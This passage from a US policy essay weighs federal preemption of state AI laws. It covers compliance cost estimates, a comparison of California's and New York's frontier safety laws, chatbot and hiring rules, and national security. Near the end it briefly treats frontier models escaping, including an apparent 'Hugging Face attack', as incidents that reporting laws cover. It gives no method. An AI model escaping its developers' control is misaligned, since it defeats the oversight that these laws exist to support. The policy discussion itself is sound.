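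His main premise was that differing state laws are expensive to obey. For example, he complained that the AI Act in his own state, Colorado, imposed costs on people who used AI for purposes such as hiring, and he had asked the legislature to revise it. He had made a similar point about privacy in 2019, when he called a federal law the "first best solution" and said that differing state requirements created challenges for companies.

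He also wrote that when a state passes a bad law, "the answer is to improve" it. Colorado replaced its AI Act six months later. This is some evidence that preemption isn't needed, since a state fixed a law its own attorney general disliked, although a federal lawsuit had added to the pressure.

In September 2026 Weiser signed a letter demanding a "prohibition on preemption of state laws", in the Illinois Attorney General's words, with no exception for a robust federal law. Taken literally, that contradicts what he had told Congress ten months earlier. He does not appear to have explained the difference publicly. He may have judged that no bill before Congress met his condition, or lost confidence in federal enforcement after President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which he had threatened to challenge in court. Or he may have wanted federal testing enough to sign the whole letter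 despite wording on preemption that he would not have chosen.

A practical problem with Weiser's proposal is that someone has to decide whether the federal law is robust. Congress normally writes a preemption clause at the same time as the federal rules, before anyone has seen an agency apply them. If the agency later weakened its rules, the states would already have lost their own laws.

Congress could deal with this by making preemption conditional. A state reporting rule would give way only while an equivalent federal rule was in force, and would revive if the agency repealed that rule. California already does something similar voluntarily by accepting compliance with any federal reporting rule that it designates as equivalent or stricter. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's law has a similar provision but also requires a simultaneous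 copy of the federal report.

So if Congress enacted a 72-hour reporting rule without preempting any state law, developers might still need to write only one report. They might reasonably worry that a hostile state would refuse to designate the federal rule as equivalent to its own, but Congress could let a court decide that question. This would intrude on the states much less than abolishing their reporting laws.

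### What a patchwork costs

Supporters of one national standard often start by citing the number of AI bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in March 2026 that the states were going in "fifty different directions" and pointed to 1,200 AI bills introduced that year. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), published by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, quotes Sacks to dispute his claim.

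Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, placed specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. Many of the rest covered government spending or governments' own use of AI. Wyoming, for example, funded AI education. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reaches a similar result by looking only at bills that could have affected private AI companies. Of 210 such bills in 2025, about 20 passed.

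These counts are a good answer to Sacks, but they do not measure how much the laws conflict. Two laws that contradict each other could cause more trouble than thirty that agree. Hayden's count also stops at the end of 2025. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought most earlier state bills were harmless, but he argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that a patchwork was now forming.

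The Chamber of Commerce has published the largest cost estimates. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) took a study of how Colorado's original AI Act would affect the state's economy and used an economic model to extend it to the whole country. They concluded that a 1% fall in productivity could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030.

But this calculation is based on Colorado's requirements applying everywhere, in which case there would be no patchwork. If the estimate is right, it is a reason to oppose Colorado's rules at any level of government, because a federal law with the same duties would do the same damage.

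Other industry figures also measure the burden of regulation rather than the extra burden of obeying several governments. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Crenshaw and Richards say that California's new privacy, cybersecurity and automated decision rules will cost small businesses there nearly $16,000 a year each, and AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* discusses the state's official assessment of such rules. Both concern the cost of one state's rules.

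None of these estimates measures the cost of a patchwork, because none compares what a company spends obeying several states' laws with what it would spend obeying only the strictest one.

The Chamber's survey comes closer to the question, finding that 65% of small businesses worried about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The Chamber surveyed 3,870 businesses in June 2025, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*. Colorado's Act had not taken effect then and California had not yet enacted its frontier law, so most of these owners were describing expected costs rather than actual spending. A third also said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. This is again a reaction to strict rules and could apply equally to a federal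 law.

Crenshaw and Richards make a better argument when they say that companies operating nationwide are effectively bound by the most restrictive state. This lowers the compliance costs of the patchwork, because a company can often adopt one policy for the whole country. But it also means California's legislature can end up writing rules for Texans, who never voted for it. How much that matters depends on the rule. Texans lose little if a developer publishes a safety plan to satisfy California, and they can read the plan too. They have more reason to object if California changes what a chatbot will tell them.

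### How far the California and New York laws conflict

The California and New York laws were quite different at first. New York's law, as first enacted in December 2025, required yearly outside audits, banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and carried penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that the legislature would amend it. In March 2026 she signed a version that drops the audits and the ban and copies much of California's text. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a "remarkably rapid" case of another state following California.

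Cooley, a law firm, describes the differences that remain.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protections specific to frontier AI | Yes | No |
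| Large developers must register and pay a fee | No | Yes |
| Regulator has broad power to make rules | No | Yes |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |

None of these differences forces a developer to break one law to obey the other. A developer can report to both states within 72 hours and publish one safety framework that satisfies both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that New York's deadline depends on when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so lawyers would have to check when that period begins. But the heaviest duties in both states fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford the legal work. Cooley concluded that a harmonised approach to compliance "is feasible".

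The two laws might diverge again. New York's new regulator can consider additional reporting requirements, and another state could pass the kind of audit rule that New York dropped. New York brought its law closer to California's by giving up its own strongest protections, so people who think frontier models need outside audits have reason to see the similarity as only a partial success.

### Hiring, chatbots and privacy

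State and local rules on hiring software have differed more. New York City requires employers to measure how often a system selects people from different demographic groups. Colorado's original Act required an impact assessment but did not specify a fairness measure. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that a system that complies with one law may not comply with the other. When an employer combines software from several vendors, each vendor may have documented compliance with a different law.

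This is a real burden, though an employer could obey both laws by doing both assessments. It is smaller now that Colorado has repealed its version, as Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

Laws on chatbots may be a more lasting problem. Hayden found ten such laws in eight states by the end of 2025. Enforcement also varies. California lets people harmed by companion chatbots sue, while a New Hampshire AI law relies on the state attorney general. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* describes researchers' concern that inconsistent definitions make compliance harder and distract developers from safeguards against known risks to children.

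Federal minimum standards could answer much of this objection if Congress also set common definitions. States could then add protections for children without each writing its own definition of a companion chatbot.

Privacy law gives some idea of how companies cope when Congress does nothing. Most of the twenty state statutes follow Virginia's. They let people see, delete and move their data and opt out of its sale, and leave enforcement to the attorney general. *Beyond GDPR* (2026) also finds a common baseline in what companies must disclose. National companies generally follow California's rules everywhere. They still have to reconcile twenty definitions of terms such as "sale" and "sensitive data", but that is far less work than running twenty separate privacy programmes.

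Adam Kovacevich, a lobbyist who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, conceded in Axios' *Notes from inside the policy patchwork* (2024) that when states copy one another's model bills, "company compliance isn't too difficult". He said this before most of the current AI laws existed, and his point would not apply to a state that writes its own definitions.

### Startups and competition with China

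Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that a large company can afford lawyers in every state but a startup cannot. This is plausible for a small company selling a hiring tool or a chatbot, but much less so for frontier AI, because the California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and few startups could afford to train one. These laws usually don't cover a startup that builds a product on someone else's model, though Cooley advises companies that retrain or substantially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered.

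The same article says that Chinese companies benefit from a single national framework, though it concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". But the total burden of the rules slows a developer down, not the number of governments that wrote them. Federal safety testing could easily delay a new American model longer than a few extra filings in California and New York would. Someone worried mainly about losing to China should therefore care more about how strict the federal law is than about whether state reporting rules survive.

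The September signers would also object to the goal. They asked Congress to seek international cooperation to "pace AI advancement", so they would not consider every delay harmful.

### National security and frontier safety

The national security warnings in the September letter are also the best argument against part of its demand, especially since attorneys general conceded in May 2025 that some national security issues are federal matters. An AI company could reply that if frontier models are this dangerous, the federal government should make the rules because it has the intelligence agencies, and the states should stay out.

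The reply is convincing about some state powers. Suppose the federal government urgently needs a new model to defend power companies against a foreign attack, but New York forbids its release because the developer has not finished testing it. One state should not be able to make that decision for the whole country. New York's original law might have given the state that power, because it banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

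The reply is much less convincing about the current laws. Besides reporting incidents, large developers must publish safety frameworks and send regulators summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. None of this limits what the federal government can do. New York bars large developers from operating frontier models in the state unless they register and pay a fee, but that is easy to do.

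State reporting does create one security risk, because more offices will hold sensitive details about how a model escaped. Congress could reduce that risk by setting security standards for the reports. Some state agencies also have experience with this kind of reporting. New York gave the job to its Department of Financial Services, which already receives reports of cyberattacks from the companies it regulates. An attack on New York's banks could also be a national emergency, but that isn't considered a reason to report it only to the federal government.

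#### Preempting frontier safety law only

Congress could preempt state laws on frontier safety and leave consumer and child protection to the states. Much of the opposition already accepts leaving those protections to the states. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. Hayden, who thinks narrow preemption can be useful, prefers a proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

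The two main arguments for preemption apply to different laws. National security is a reason to preempt frontier safety laws, but those are few, similar to one another, and aimed at rich companies, so preempting them would save little money. Compliance costs are a better reason to preempt laws on chatbots and hiring, which affect many more companies and vary more, but even the Chamber would partly leave those laws to the states. A bill that preempted only frontier safety laws would therefore do little for the coffee shop owner whom Crenshaw and Richards describe as afraid to use AI across state lines.

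Congress would also have to say which laws are about frontier safety. In June 2026, state legislators from more than 40 states wrote to Congress against the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted laws on the development of AI models. They warned that these included laws on training models with copyrighted works or child abuse images, and laws against building AI that discriminates (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also predicted that companies would use the preemption clause in court against laws that Congress never meant to touch. They went too far in saying that the draft had no federal framework to replace state protections. It had one for frontier AI, but nothing to replace most of the laws they listed.

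A better clause would define the preempted laws by the danger they address. California and New York already define "catastrophic risk" the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If Congress preempted only rules about that risk, a state could still ban child abuse images from training data, even though such a ban regulates how developers build models.

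This would not settle every case. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, and a state might pass a law about AI break-ins that cause a few million dollars of damage. A developer would then face a federal rule for the worst escapes and a state rule for smaller ones, and it might not know in the first hours which kind of escape it was dealing with.

Preempting only frontier safety law is easier to defend than the broad preemption Congress considered in 2025, but there is still little evidence for it. A developer can obey California's and New York's laws at once, and both states are willing to accept an equivalent federal incident report. If Congress has to offer some preemption to get a strong safety law passed, it could stop states from blocking a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, as Anthropic's draft would, and leave their reporting laws in place. Neither state would lose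 a power it now uses. But if a federal regulator later refused to stop a dangerous model, a state that learned of the danger from its own incident reports could warn the public but not order the developer to stop.
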